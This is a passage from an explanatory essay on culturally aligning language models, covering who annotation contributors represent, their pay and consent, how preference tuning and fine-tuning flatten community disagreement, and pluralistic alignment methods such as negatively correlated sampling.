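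Developers can correct some imbalances by giving underrepresented people more weight or by selecting a balanced subset, as *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) did for the Community Alignment dataset, whose Indian annotators were 69% male before balancing. These corrections work only for recorded characteristics, and they can't add groups that are missing from a dataset, as people who speak only Amharic are from PRISM.

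### When a few informed people are enough

Developers don't always need a representative sample. Research on cultural consensus supports relying on a few informed members of a community when practical knowledge is widely shared, because almost anyone else in the community would have given the same answer. For example, a few informed Japanese people can tell developers whether a potted plant is a poor hospital gift.

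Guo and colleagues collected some evidence on which questions are like this. They asked native-speaking annotators whether they knew the correct answers to CARE questions without looking them up. The table gives the share of questions whose answers they said they knew.

| Type of question | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural commonsense | 100% | 90% | 93% |
| Social norms | 96% | 100% | 87% |
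| Opinions | 53% | 90% | 87% |
| Cultural entities | 50% | 70% | 17% |
| Literacy | 56% | 20% | 23% |

CARE's small panels are easiest to defend on norms and everyday commonsense, where the annotators nearly always felt sure of the answer. Two students can tell a developer things about greetings and visits that few people have written down. Search engines covered these subjects poorly, and in the researchers' tests the best web page on a question about Chinese social norms scored an average of only 2.69 out of 10.

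The defence is weaker for proverbs, dishes and historical figures. A Japanese annotator who knows 17% of the answers about cultural entities has to look up the rest. A second annotator with a similar education would probably have the same gaps, so a specialist or a good reference book would help the developer more. The annotators also judged their own knowledge, and someone can be confident about a custom that has since changed in their home country.

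The claim to represent a community is even weaker when the community's label covers too many people. Two Arabic speakers can't know the etiquette of all 22 Arab League countries. Even within one country, a student may know how people her own age decline an invitation but not what her grandmother would consider rude. To address this, a few Aya contributors wrote examples with their grandparents.

Developers have good reason to prefer the answer of someone who knows more than others, for example about what to take to a hospital. This reason does not apply to questions of value. Two sisters who disagree about how much they owe a cousin may both know everything about their family's customs. Choosing one sister as the informant would settle the disagreement without giving any reason to prefer her view.

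### What representing a community could mean

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of representation in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). In the formal sense, a group authorises a representative to act for it, or holds the representative to account afterwards. An elected member of parliament is both authorised and accountable. In the descriptive sense, a representative resembles the group, as an accurate sample of voters resembles the electorate. In the symbolic sense, a representative stands for the group because people accept it as a symbol, as many accept a flag or a monarch. In the substantive sense, a representative acts in the group's interests and responds to its wishes.

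Contributors come closest to representing their communities in the descriptive sense, by resembling them. CARE's raters share a language and a background with the people they represent, but are better educated than most. Only a group can resemble a divided community, and PRISM's British and American samples are the best attempt at this among these datasets. Pitkin pointed out that a sample resembling a population is good evidence of what the population thinks, but that resemblance alone doesn't entitle anyone to make decisions for it.

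Contributors have no formal standing as representatives, because researchers choose them and people in Osaka or Cairo can't instruct or replace them. Whether they represent a community substantively depends on the results. A conscientious student might serve other Egyptians very well, but rating answers from 1 to 10 leaves little room to do so, since the student can mark an answer down but can't object to the question or to how a company will use the model. Contributors may also represent their community symbolically, for instance when a developer advertises that native speakers helped build its product. That may reassure users whether or not the answers are good.

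Even if resemblance is this limited, a developer may still have reason to look for community members. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women? A Contingent "Yes"*, identified four contexts in which disadvantaged groups benefit from representatives who are like them. The argument is about politics, but it partly carries over to choosing whose answers to train on. Two of the contexts concern communication. Where a group has reason to mistrust outsiders, its members may speak more openly to one of their own. Where its interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that nobody has yet worked out what the group wants on an issue, a representative with the same experience is more likely to react as the group would. The other two contexts are past political subordination and doubts about a government's legitimacy. In these, seeing people like themselves in office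 can show members of the group that they are fit to rule, and can strengthen their attachment to the political system.

Many communities have not yet worked out what their interests in language models are. Few have debated how a chatbot should write a story about diabetes, but the Xhosa participants in Ochieng and colleagues' study could tell when such a story lacked local detail.

But Mansbridge expects the benefit to come through better deliberation, and a person who rates an answer 3 isn't deliberating with anyone. Ochieng and colleagues held focus groups, where people could explain themselves. Aya's volunteers went further. They debated how their languages should appear in the dataset and challenged the coordinators' assumptions about what counted as a separate language and what was a regional dialect. By the standard of deliberation, Aya has a better claim to represent some communities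 than CARE does, even though Aya's volunteers were unpaid and its sampling was haphazard.

Even where resemblance helps, some members of a group represent it better than others. Mansbridge (2023), in *Contingent Yes Revisited*, agrees that the better choice varies with context. But *Reevaluating the Contingent Yes*, an introduction to essays on the subject, notes that admitting some women represent women poorly can seem to support having more men in politics. Similarly, a developer could use the point that Egyptian students are not typical Egyptians as an excuse to consult no Egyptians, when it would be better to recruit other Egyptians too.

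The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò has criticised deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group happens to be present. He thinks this gives disproportionate power to the group's elite (*Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò*, interview in Jacobin, 2022). Contributor panels are open to the same criticism. Someone from a village without reliable internet is unlikely to join an American university's annotation project, so deferring to "the Arab rater" usually means deferring to an educated Arab with a good connection and, often, good English.

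### Speaking for oneself and speaking for others

Whether contributors try to speak for anyone else depends partly on their instructions. Kirk and colleagues gave PRISM's participants no rules about what a good answer looks like and asked them to rate replies as they saw fit, so each participant spoke only for themselves. Guo and colleagues asked CARE's annotators to rank answers by cultural appropriateness, which requires judging what other people expect. A rater who likes potted plants should still mark down an answer that recommends one if their community would consider it inappropriate.

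Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. She is concerned that speakers' social position affects what they notice and how listeners interpret what they say, and that privileged people who speak for others can end up reinforcing those others' exclusion. CARE's raters share a language with the people they judge for but may differ from them in class, region or religion, so the problem can arise even between two Egyptians.

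In "The Problem of Speaking for Others," Alcoff does not conclude that people should speak only for themselves. She recalls a lecturer whose audience expected a talk on politics. He announced that as a white man he didn't feel qualified to speak for feminist and postcolonial perspectives, and he disappointed the audience by talking about architecture instead. Language models would have a similar problem if developers refused to use any answer that lacked a community's full authority, because the models would go on giving American answers.

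Alcoff recommends that, before speaking for others, people examine why they want to, how their own position affects what they say, to whom they are accountable, and what effects their words are likely to have. These questions apply more to developers than to contributors, because developers turn thousands of ratings from contributors into a model, call it aligned with Chinese or Arab culture, and decide where to sell it.

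Probably no contributor to these datasets agreed to represent a people. Aya's "Language Ambassadors" came closest, because they took on a public role on behalf of their languages, but they did so within the project, and speakers of Telugu or Malagasy did not elect them. PRISM's consent form covered participants' own "preferences and perceptions" and included no request to represent a country. Researchers later grouped the participants by region and reported which models did better in Asia or Africa.

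A person can become a representative without agreeing to it. In *Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Wendy Salkin argues that someone becomes an informal representative when and because an audience treats that person as speaking or acting for a group, which she calls "audience conferral". A Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences interview, *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others*, gives the example of the only Black person in a room, whom the others treat as speaking for all Black people. Aya's one Zulu volunteer was in a similar position, since any model trained on Aya learns from that person alone how Zulu speakers answer questions.

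Someone wrongly treated as a group's spokesperson may not be able to correct the mistake by objecting. The philosophers Townsend and Lupin discuss people who are still treated this way even though neither they nor the group accept it, and even when they keep denying it. An anonymous rater has even less chance of correcting the mistake, because the rater may never find out how a company described the ratings or which models used them.

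### What contributors are told, paid and able to withdraw

Contributors' own interests matter too, whether or not they represent anyone. Guo and colleagues told their annotators that taking part was voluntary and that the data would be used to make language models more culturally aware. They collected no personal data, which protected the annotators' privacy but makes it harder for others to check how region, age or religion might have affected the ratings.

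*GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, offers a reasonable compromise by describing its nine annotators by national team. With three people per country, individual profiles could have identified them. It also argues that researchers should publish how much they pay, not only that they paid. Its own rates followed the institution's scales for short-term consultants, which differ by country. These scales may suit local wages, but people can earn different amounts for the same work.

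PRISM paid participants £9 an hour. They took 70 minutes on average, so a typical participant earned about £10.50. The hourly rate was below the UK's main minimum wage at the time, £10.42, though that minimum doesn't usually cover such online work. In many of the other participants' countries, £9 would have bought more. Participants who left partway through a stage weren't paid for that stage. Aya's volunteers earned points on a public leaderboard, and many took part because they wanted their languages to have a place in new technology. The organisers sent gifts to thank committed volunteers but couldn't get them to Somalia, Yemen or Palestine; shipping one T-shirt to Palestine would have cost $294.

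Low pay is easier to accept when a project is for research or the public good, but open data rarely stays within research. Aya's licence allows commercial use. Kirk and colleagues told PRISM participants in the consent form that their data would be used for research and released publicly for future research. But the dataset's terms also permit people to develop AI systems with it, and the licence for the participants' own text doesn't exclude commercial products. Kirk and colleagues call the participation "thin" because contributors don't usually share in the profits and the researchers can't give them any power over the models that companies release.

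Participants in PRISM could withdraw their data by email within 14 days of submitting it. The researchers also promise to remove a person's entries on request, within 30 days of confirming the requester's identity. These options help, but deleting an entry from the public dataset doesn't delete other people's copies or remove its influence from models already trained on it. A contributor who wants to withdraw an account of a family dispute or a religious doubt would therefore do best to withdraw it before the dataset is released.

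Contributors' consent also covers only what is theirs to share. A volunteer can agree to share her own account of a funeral, but if it includes a rite that her community doesn't discuss with outsiders, other people have an interest in it too. Some communities claim collective control over such material.

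## What happens to disagreement within a community?

Even a perfectly representative panel of contributors would disagree about many questions, because the community does. A single model trained on their answers and ratings can lose these real differences of opinion by giving one answer for the whole group. This loss is called flattening, and how much it matters depends on how much the community's members differ.

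### How much people in one country differ

*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies that surveyed people from 32 countries or groups of countries. The studies used four of Hofstede's scales: acceptance of unequal power, individualism, competitiveness (which Hofstede called "masculinity") and discomfort with uncertainty. Depending on the scale, 79% to 84% of the variation lay within countries rather than between them.

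These shares describe variation between samples, such as one company's managers or one university's students, because the researchers had only each sample's average. Averaging hides the differences between people in the same sample, so the share within countries is probably even larger for individuals. Hofstede reported that country accounted for only 4.2% of the variation in individual survey answers, and a later reanalysis of the same data put the figure at 1% to 7%. Single survey answers are noisy, though, which makes countries look less important than they are. Some of the variation within countries may also come from differences between the 558 studies, which took place in different decades and used several questionnaires.

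To see what such percentages mean, suppose individualism follows a bell curve in every country, and we pick one person at random from each of two countries whose averages differ by a typical amount. If differences between countries account for 20% of the variation among individuals, the person from the less individualist country will be the more individualist of the two about 35% of the time. If they account for only 4.2%, this will happen about 43% of the time, which is close to a coin flip.

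Occupation predicted some values better than country did. Seven broad occupational groups accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance of unequal power. Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work-related values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away. They don't expect this to hold for language, food or traditions, which country may still predict best.

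A model can therefore give every Japanese user the same warning about potted plants and leave out little disagreement, but it would leave out much more if it gave every Nigerian user the same view of what people owe their cousins.

### From 60% of raters to 98% of answers

Suppose 60% of contributors prefer answer A, which says that a cousin's wedding should come before a work commitment, and 40% prefer answer B, which says that work can come first. A developer collects many ratings of this pair and uses them for preference tuning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A wins 60% of comparisons when the gap between the two hidden scores is

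$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.405.$$

The DPO formula links each answer's score to its probability. Subtracting B's score from A's and rearranging gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times 1.5^{1/\beta}.$$

If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, the fraction on the right is 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds of A are then $1.5^{10}$, or about 57.7 to 1. The fully trained model gives A about 98% of the time and B, which two in five contributors chose, about 2% of the time. With $\beta$ at 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the model keeps the 60–40 split.

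Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell proved the general result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025). It also holds for the older two-step procedure with a reward model. Training in effect takes the share of raters who prefer each answer and raises it to the power $1/\beta$. Developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. The table shows how often a fully trained model would give A, starting from equal odds.

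| Raters who prefer A | $\beta$ = 1 | $\beta$ = 0.5 | $\beta$ = 0.1 | $\beta$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Setting $\beta$ to 1 is not a practical solution, because $\beta$ also controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose the starting model gave A only 1% of the time, perhaps because its pretraining text mostly reflected another culture's view of family duty. With $\beta$ at 1, tuning would raise this to just 1.5%. With $\beta$ at 0.1 it would reach 37%, so the model would still usually give the answer that most of the community rejects. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, "preference collapse", in which the starting model almost never gives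 one of the answers and tuning can't bring it back. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the older two-step procedure.)

Amplifying a majority can be useful. In one widely used preference dataset, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random error. If 60% of raters notice a factual mistake and the rest miss it because they are tired, a model that avoids the mistake 98% of the time is an improvement. But the training pairs don't record why raters disagreed, so a 40% minority who were careless would produce the same data as a 40% minority who see family duty differently.

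The calculation assumes that training continues until the loss reaches its minimum, which rarely happens. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens in practice, using survey answers from the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. GPT-3.5 turned the questions into short exchanges, with replies expressing each possible opinion. In the training pairs, the preferred replies followed the country's real split of opinion and the rejected ones were random.

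The researchers first trained Pythia-2.8B, a small model, to imitate the preferred replies, then applied DPO. After imitation, the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's distribution of opinions and the country's was 0.12 to 0.14, where 0 is a perfect match. After DPO, it was 0.33 to 0.39. The model got better at ranking replies expressing the most common opinion above the alternatives, but worse at ranking those expressing the least common opinion above the alternatives. GPT-2 Large, an even smaller model, also moved away from the country's distribution during DPO.

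In theory, starting from a model that has already learned the split doesn't help either. A model trained by imitation to give A 60% of the time starts with odds of 1.5 to 1 for A, and DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1 raises A's share to almost 99%.

### Averaging the ratings first

A developer can lose the minority's preferences before training begins. Suppose ten people rate both answers from 1 to 10. Six give A an 8 and B a 4, and the other four do the reverse. A's average is 6.4 and B's is 5.6. If the developer builds training pairs from the averages, A is labeled the preferred answer, and the data no longer show that four people disagreed. No choice of $\beta$ can then preserve the split, because the loss keeps falling as A becomes more likely relative to B.

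Averaging doesn't always favor the majority. If the six people rate A 7 and B 6, while the other four rate A 2 and B 9, B wins by 7.2 to 5.0 even though most people prefer A. Giving weight to strong feelings may be fair, but a developer who averages ratings gives them that weight without deciding to.

Averaging can also favour a compromise. In the first example, a third answer that explained both views and got a 7 from everyone would beat both A and B. Many users would probably prefer such an answer, but it can win only if somebody writes it.

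CARE collects each rating from one person, so a minority view can influence the model only if someone who holds it happens to rate a relevant question.

### One answer for 14 countries

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have DPO's built-in tendency to amplify majorities, but it can also flatten opinion. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters to answer World Values Survey questions as particular people from 14 countries, including Nigeria, Tajikistan, Uruguay and New Zealand. Each prompt gave a real respondent's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. They trained the models on the answers of 20 respondents per country and tested them on 80 others. The 31 questions covered subjects such as trust, immigration, religion and democracy, and each had three wordings.

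The study has two main measures. Both use a similarity score, $S$, which is 1 for identical answers and gives partial credit for near misses on graded questions. If $h_i$ is person $i$'s real answer and $m_i$ is the model's answer as that person, then

$$\text{alignment} = \text{average of } S(m_i, h_i), \qquad \text{diversity} = 1 - \text{average of } S(m_i, m_j),$$

where persons $i$ and $j$ come from different countries. The researchers multiplied both by 100.

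Training raised every model's alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points but sharply reduced diversity. The table compares the models before and after training on all 14 countries.

| Model | Diversity | Different answers per question | Matches the most common human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 2.48 → 1.07 | 41% → 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 2.06 → 1.51 | 41% → 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 2.31 → 1.65 | 42% → 57% |
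| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 2.66 → 1.06 | 41% → 56% |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 2.39 → 1.42 | 39% → 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 2.64 → 1.19 | 40% → 55% |
| Real respondents | 37.9 | 3.61 | 50% |

The researchers also trained a version of each model without the American and Australian respondents, and diversity was again below 11. In the most extreme case, Gemma 2 gained 2.2 points of alignment while its diversity fell from 17.5 to 0.5, so it gave almost the same answer whichever country the person came from.

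Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to follow the majority, but their figures support this only in part. A model that loses variety in its answers can drop the majority's view as well as minority views. After training, Gemma 2 gave barely more than one answer per question, yet it matched the most common human answer only 48% of the time, so it must often have settled on a less popular one. Asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the tuned models said "not very much" every time. On religious attendance, one version of Qwen3 mostly gave an answer that only 6% of people had chosen.

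The alignment score does little to discourage this. On the question about trust, a model that always answered "somewhat" would score about 79 out of 100, and one that always answered "not very much" would score 74. A model that reproduced the real spread of answers, but without matching answers to the people who gave them, would score only 73.

The diversity score is also a poor measure of disagreement inside a community, because it compares only people from different countries. Suppose two countries are both split 60–40 for yes. Two people, one from each country, disagree 48% of the time, so a faithful model would score 48. A model that always said yes for the first country and no for the second would score 100, even though it never gave the minority's answer in the first or the majority's answer in the second. The number of different answers per question comes closer to measuring what a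 community loses, and it fell towards 1.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that training may harm groups whose views the models already predicted poorly. Qwen2.5's alignment with one such Nigerian group fell from 51.5 to 37.6. But three of the six models improved on the same group when trained on data from all 14 countries. All six got worse only when the training data left out Americans and Australians, which is puzzling because Nigerians then made up a larger share of the data.

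### Why did imitation lose the split?

In theory, imitation should preserve disagreement. If 60% of the example answers say yes and a model says yes with probability $q$, its average loss is

$$-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q).$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when $q$ is 0.6. It rises to 1.58 when $q$ is 0.98, so training should push an overconfident model back towards the real split.

Much of the collapse probably comes from how the researchers obtained the answers. A model assigns a probability to every possible reply, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses among them. At a temperature of 1, the model gives each reply as often as its probability suggests, while at 0 it always gives the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues used 0 so that others could reproduce their results exactly. At that setting, even a model that had perfectly learned a 60–40 split in favor of yes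 would answer yes every time.

Temperature can't be the whole explanation, because the untuned models gave two or more answers per question. Their answers changed with the description of the person, while the tuned models' answers mostly did not. But a well-trained model could also behave like the tuned ones. Suppose 70% of young people and 55% of old people would say yes. A model that had learned these figures and gave its best single guess would say yes for both groups. Personal details often predict values only weakly, as Taras and colleagues found for age and gender. Some of the variety in the untuned models' answers may have come from stereotypes, in which case losing it would have made the models more accurate.

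The training data may also have contributed. Twenty people per country is a small sample from which to learn who holds which view. The researchers also selected the data to include varied responses, so the most common answer in the training data may not have been the most common in the population. This could explain why some models settled on unpopular answers.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that fine-tuning can change only a narrow part of a model's internal activity, so the model keeps the strongest cultural signals and loses the fainter ones. For each question, they recorded the 100 most active units in each layer before and after training. In most cases, less than 10% of the most active units were still among the most active afterwards, and the tuned models did not use enough new ones to make up the difference. This is consistent with their explanation, but they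 say it does not establish a cause. Training on short multiple-choice answers might change a model's internal activity in this way whatever the subject.

A simple check would be to look at the probabilities the tuned models assign to each option, not just their top answer. Studies that train and test models on whole distributions of answers have found much less collapse. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven models to reproduce each country's spread of answers to World Values Survey questions, then tested them on countries and questions left out of training. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average score of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B rose from 0.61 to 0.82. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) did the same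 for groups within the population, using 70,000 group responses to opinion polls, and reduced the gap between models and people by up to 46%.

However, little of the gain in the first of these studies came from learning about particular countries. When Cao and colleagues replaced the country in the prompt with a random one, the tuned Llama 3 still scored 0.79. It had mostly learned how people in general spread their answers across the options in a survey question. The answers of every model they tested, tuned or not, varied less from country to country than people's answers do.

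### Is there a shared answer at all?

Communities agree on some questions and not on others, and a model should ideally reflect this. Cultural consensus theory, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced in 1986, helps researchers tell these questions apart without knowing the right answers in advance. It assumes that people who know a shared culture well will give similar answers, while those who know it less well will differ from them and from one another.

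In the simplest version, each person has a "competence" between 0 and 1, which measures how well they know the shared answers. After a correction for guessing, the agreement between two people equals the product of their competences. Two people with competences of 0.9 have an agreement of 0.81, while people with competences of 0.9 and 0.3 have an agreement of 0.27. Researchers can estimate each person's competence from the agreement between every pair of people. They then estimate the shared answers, giving more weight to people with higher competence. Finally, they check how much of the pattern of agreement a single set of shared answers explains. If it explains little, the community may be divided into camps or have no common view.

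"Competence" is a reasonable name for a score on knowledge of festivals, but a misleading one for a score on values. A Nigerian who thinks that nobody owes a cousin anything may know exactly what most relatives expect and still get a low score. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), who applied the theory to language models in *Carefully Considering Culture*, warn that a high score means agreement with the prevailing answers, not better cultural knowledge.

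Researchers asked ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, how someone from each of ten countries would answer 146 World Values Survey questions. Five of the countries were ethnically fairly uniform (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands) and five were more diverse (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States). They used six versions of the prompt with each model, which gave 60 sets of answers for each country.

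For each subject, Pothugunta and Lalor separately estimated the answers shared among the models and those shared among the country's real respondents. They calculated how often the two sets of answers matched and which group had the stronger consensus. A positive number in the table's last column means the models agreed with one another more than people did.

| Subject | Countries | Shared answers that match | Models' consensus minus people's |
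|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Uniform | 88% | +0.12 |
| | Diverse | 80% | +0.23 |
| Religious values | Uniform | 80% | +0.18 |
| | Diverse | 100% | +0.17 |
| Science and technology | Uniform | 48% | +0.15 |
| | Diverse | 36% | +0.20 |
| Economic values | Uniform | 32% | +0.08 |
| | Diverse | 28% | +0.14 |
| Happiness and well-being | Uniform | 36% | −0.31 |
| | Diverse | 44% | −0.03 |

On corruption and religion, the models usually gave the prevailing answer but overstated how widely people share it. The researchers call this consensus inflation. They found a "heterogeneity gap" on science and economics, where the models' answers were similar to one another but often differed from the prevailing ones. They also found a "consensus gap" on well-being in the more uniform countries, where people's answers largely agreed and the models' did not.

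Consensus inflation is the pattern closest to flattening, and the other two are harder to interpret. The well-being questions asked, for example, whether people had gone without food or medicine in the past year. Most people in Japan or Germany probably said never, so a model that said otherwise was wrong about living conditions rather than values. The science questions used a ten-point scale, where a one-point difference counted as a mismatch, so the models' answers look less accurate than they would on the four-point scale used for corruption.

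The 60 sets of answers also came from different models and prompts, not from simulated citizens, and the temperature was 0 throughout. A strong consensus therefore shows that the models resemble one another. That is still a problem, because a Peruvian who asks a second model for another opinion may get the same one. On ethical values, however, the models agreed with one another less than people did, in both groups of countries.

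### Sounding like an outsider

Flattening also affects groups within a country. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Participants answered open questions, for instance about immigration or what it is like to be a woman in American society. Some answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of a different group would. The models answered each question 100 times from the perspective of each group.

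The models often sounded more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members. The researchers compared them using six measures on each of the four models. On the question about life in American society, the models' answers significantly resembled those of outsiders in 23 of the 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. In one answer about immigration, a model speaking as someone with impaired vision began by saying that it might not be able to see the Mexican border.

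The models' answers were also less varied than those of the group's own members, on every question and by nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. When speaking as non-binary people, the models often described the same difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. Real participants gave more complicated accounts, and one used both "he" and "they". Wang and colleagues argue that such uniformity does most harm to groups long portrayed as all alike. It can also hide differences within a group, such as between Black women and white women.

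Temperature doesn't explain these results, because Wang and colleagues set it to 1. When they raised it to 1.4, GPT-4 wrote nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's. The researchers attribute the flattening to training that rewards the most likely text. But that kind of training has its lowest loss when a model reproduces the real spread of answers, so preference tuning may be a bigger cause. The researchers suspect that preference tuning made the two GPT models especially uniform.

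Their explanation for why models imitate outsiders is more convincing. People writing on the web rarely state their identity, and much of the text that mentions blind people comes from people who can see. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a typical name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the models' answers closer to those of Black participants but did not make them match. The change worked less well for white identities.

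Community-written responses could help here. Wang and colleagues limit their argument to models trained on ordinary web text and make no claim about data that links each text to its author's identity. But CARE records nothing about who wrote each answer, so a model trained on it can't learn from the data whether older Egyptians and students see a question differently.

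## Can a model be trained to keep a community's disagreements?

Besides linking each answer to its author, developers have to decide what a model should do when the authors disagree. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) set out three possible aims. Suppose a user asks whether a cousin's wedding or a work commitment matters more, and the community again splits 60–40 in favour of putting the wedding first.

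| Aim | What the model does with the question |
|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents the range of reasonable answers in one reply: why many people would go to the wedding, why others would work, and perhaps a compromise such as attending only the ceremony |
| Steerable pluralism | Answers from a requested viewpoint. Asked to reason as someone who puts family first, it recommends the wedding for the reasons such a person would give |
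| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as the community would. Over 100 conversations, about 60 replies recommend the wedding and 40 recommend work |

The first name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if some evidence supports it or a significant part of the population agrees with it. They call an answer correct, rather than reasonable, if it can be verified or nearly everyone accepts it. A model therefore doesn't need to present opposing views about potted plants in hospitals. On contested questions, though, someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and that is partly a moral decision.

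Listing views has other drawbacks. A reply can create false balance by giving a view held by 3% of people as much space as one held by 60%. Stating how much support each view has would help, although models were poor at this in 2024. A list also gets in the way when someone only wants a message declining the invitation. Ordinary preference tuning may discourage lists, because people tend to prefer assertive answers, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that long replies often include a few perspectives already. Developers can also train models specifically to present several perspectives. An earlier system used a separate model to summarise the output of several community-specific models, while *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained one small model to present several perspectives by itself.

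Steering avoids the long list but can lead to stereotyping. If a model guesses from a name that the user is Nigerian and gives the majority's answer, it will be wrong for 40% of this community even when the guess is right. It is safer to use a view the user has stated, or to ask. Developers also can't assume that steering worked just because the answer changed. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that they need separate evidence that the new answer faithfully represents the requested viewpoint.

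Reproducing the distribution of a community's answers is useful for simulating a survey. It is a strange way to give advice, because each user asks once and gets one side by chance. A model that does this also repeats harmful views as often as people in the community hold them. This aim can conflict with explaining both sides, since a model that always explains both will never give the one-sided replies that make up the community's distribution.

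Sorensen and colleagues found that tuning usually moved the older models they tested further from the distributional aim. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between models' answers to opinion questions and those of real populations. For Google's Gemma 7B, tuning increased the distance from Japanese answers from 0.33 to 0.51 and from American answers from 0.36 to 0.52. The Japanese and American answers were only 0.26 apart. This fits the way preference tuning amplifies majorities, but the Community Alignment study found a problem that arises before anyone rates an answer.

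### What people chose and what models offered

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the Meta study that produced the Community Alignment dataset, compared the answers people prefer with those models give. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population by age, gender, education and region, and also by race in the United States.

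The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, help with a wedding toast or advice on talking to one's mother. Each participant saw 20 of them in their own language (Hindi or English in India). For each prompt, they picked their favorite of four answers. Three of the answers differed on one dimension of values, with one at each end and one in the middle. The fourth was Llama-3.3-70B's default answer. For 70% of the prompts, the dimension was one of the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which run from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression values.

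An answer scored 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if balanced, and 0 if traditional or survival-oriented. A participant's position on each axis was the average score of the answers they chose. The most common position was near the middle, but every country had many people in all four corners of the map. The five countries' distributions were similar. On everyday requests, tastes differed far more within countries than between them.

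Twenty-one leading models then answered the same prompts freely, 20 times each, and GPT-4o compared their answers with the balanced ones. In English, the models' answers were almost entirely secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both axes. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values.

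The 41% figure leaves out every case in which someone picked the default Llama answer, so it doesn't mean that people disliked 59% of the models' answers. People picked the default between 35% of the time (in India) and 61% (in the United States). Leaving out those choices also makes individual positions noisy. About 14 of an American's 20 prompts concerned the two axes, and only five or six of those would typically remain after removing the default choices. Some people probably landed in a corner by chance. The models' scores were averaged over many more answers, so chance spread them out less. The gap between people and models is probably real, but smaller than the figure suggests.

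### Four versions of one answer

The models' uniformity matters for training because preference data usually consist of choices among model-written answers. The study's main example is a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one about healing taking time. If all the answers are secular, a religious rater can only choose the best secular one. The data will then record a preference for, say, a warmer tone, but not the preference for a religious reply, and adding more raters won't recover it.

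Developers normally get the answers by running a model several times independently. Suppose the model gives a religious answer 4% of the time. The chance that four tries include at least one is

$$1 - 0.96^4 \approx 0.15.$$

This matches the study's average for traditional values, which appeared in only 15% of sets of four answers across the models. Survival-oriented values appeared in 30%. At a rate of 4%, it would take 23 replies about grief to have a 60% chance of getting one religious answer, which is too many to ask a rater to read. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because answers in different words can still express the same values.

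The researchers' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. For the grieving user, it works like this:

1. The developer sends the message to a single model and asks for four answers at once, with the instruction to "represent diverse values". The instruction doesn't mention religion.
2. The model writes a likely answer, perhaps a secular one about giving oneself time.
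3. It writes the next answer with the earlier one in view. Another secular answer would now fit the instruction badly, so an answer about faith becomes more likely. The same applies to the remaining two.
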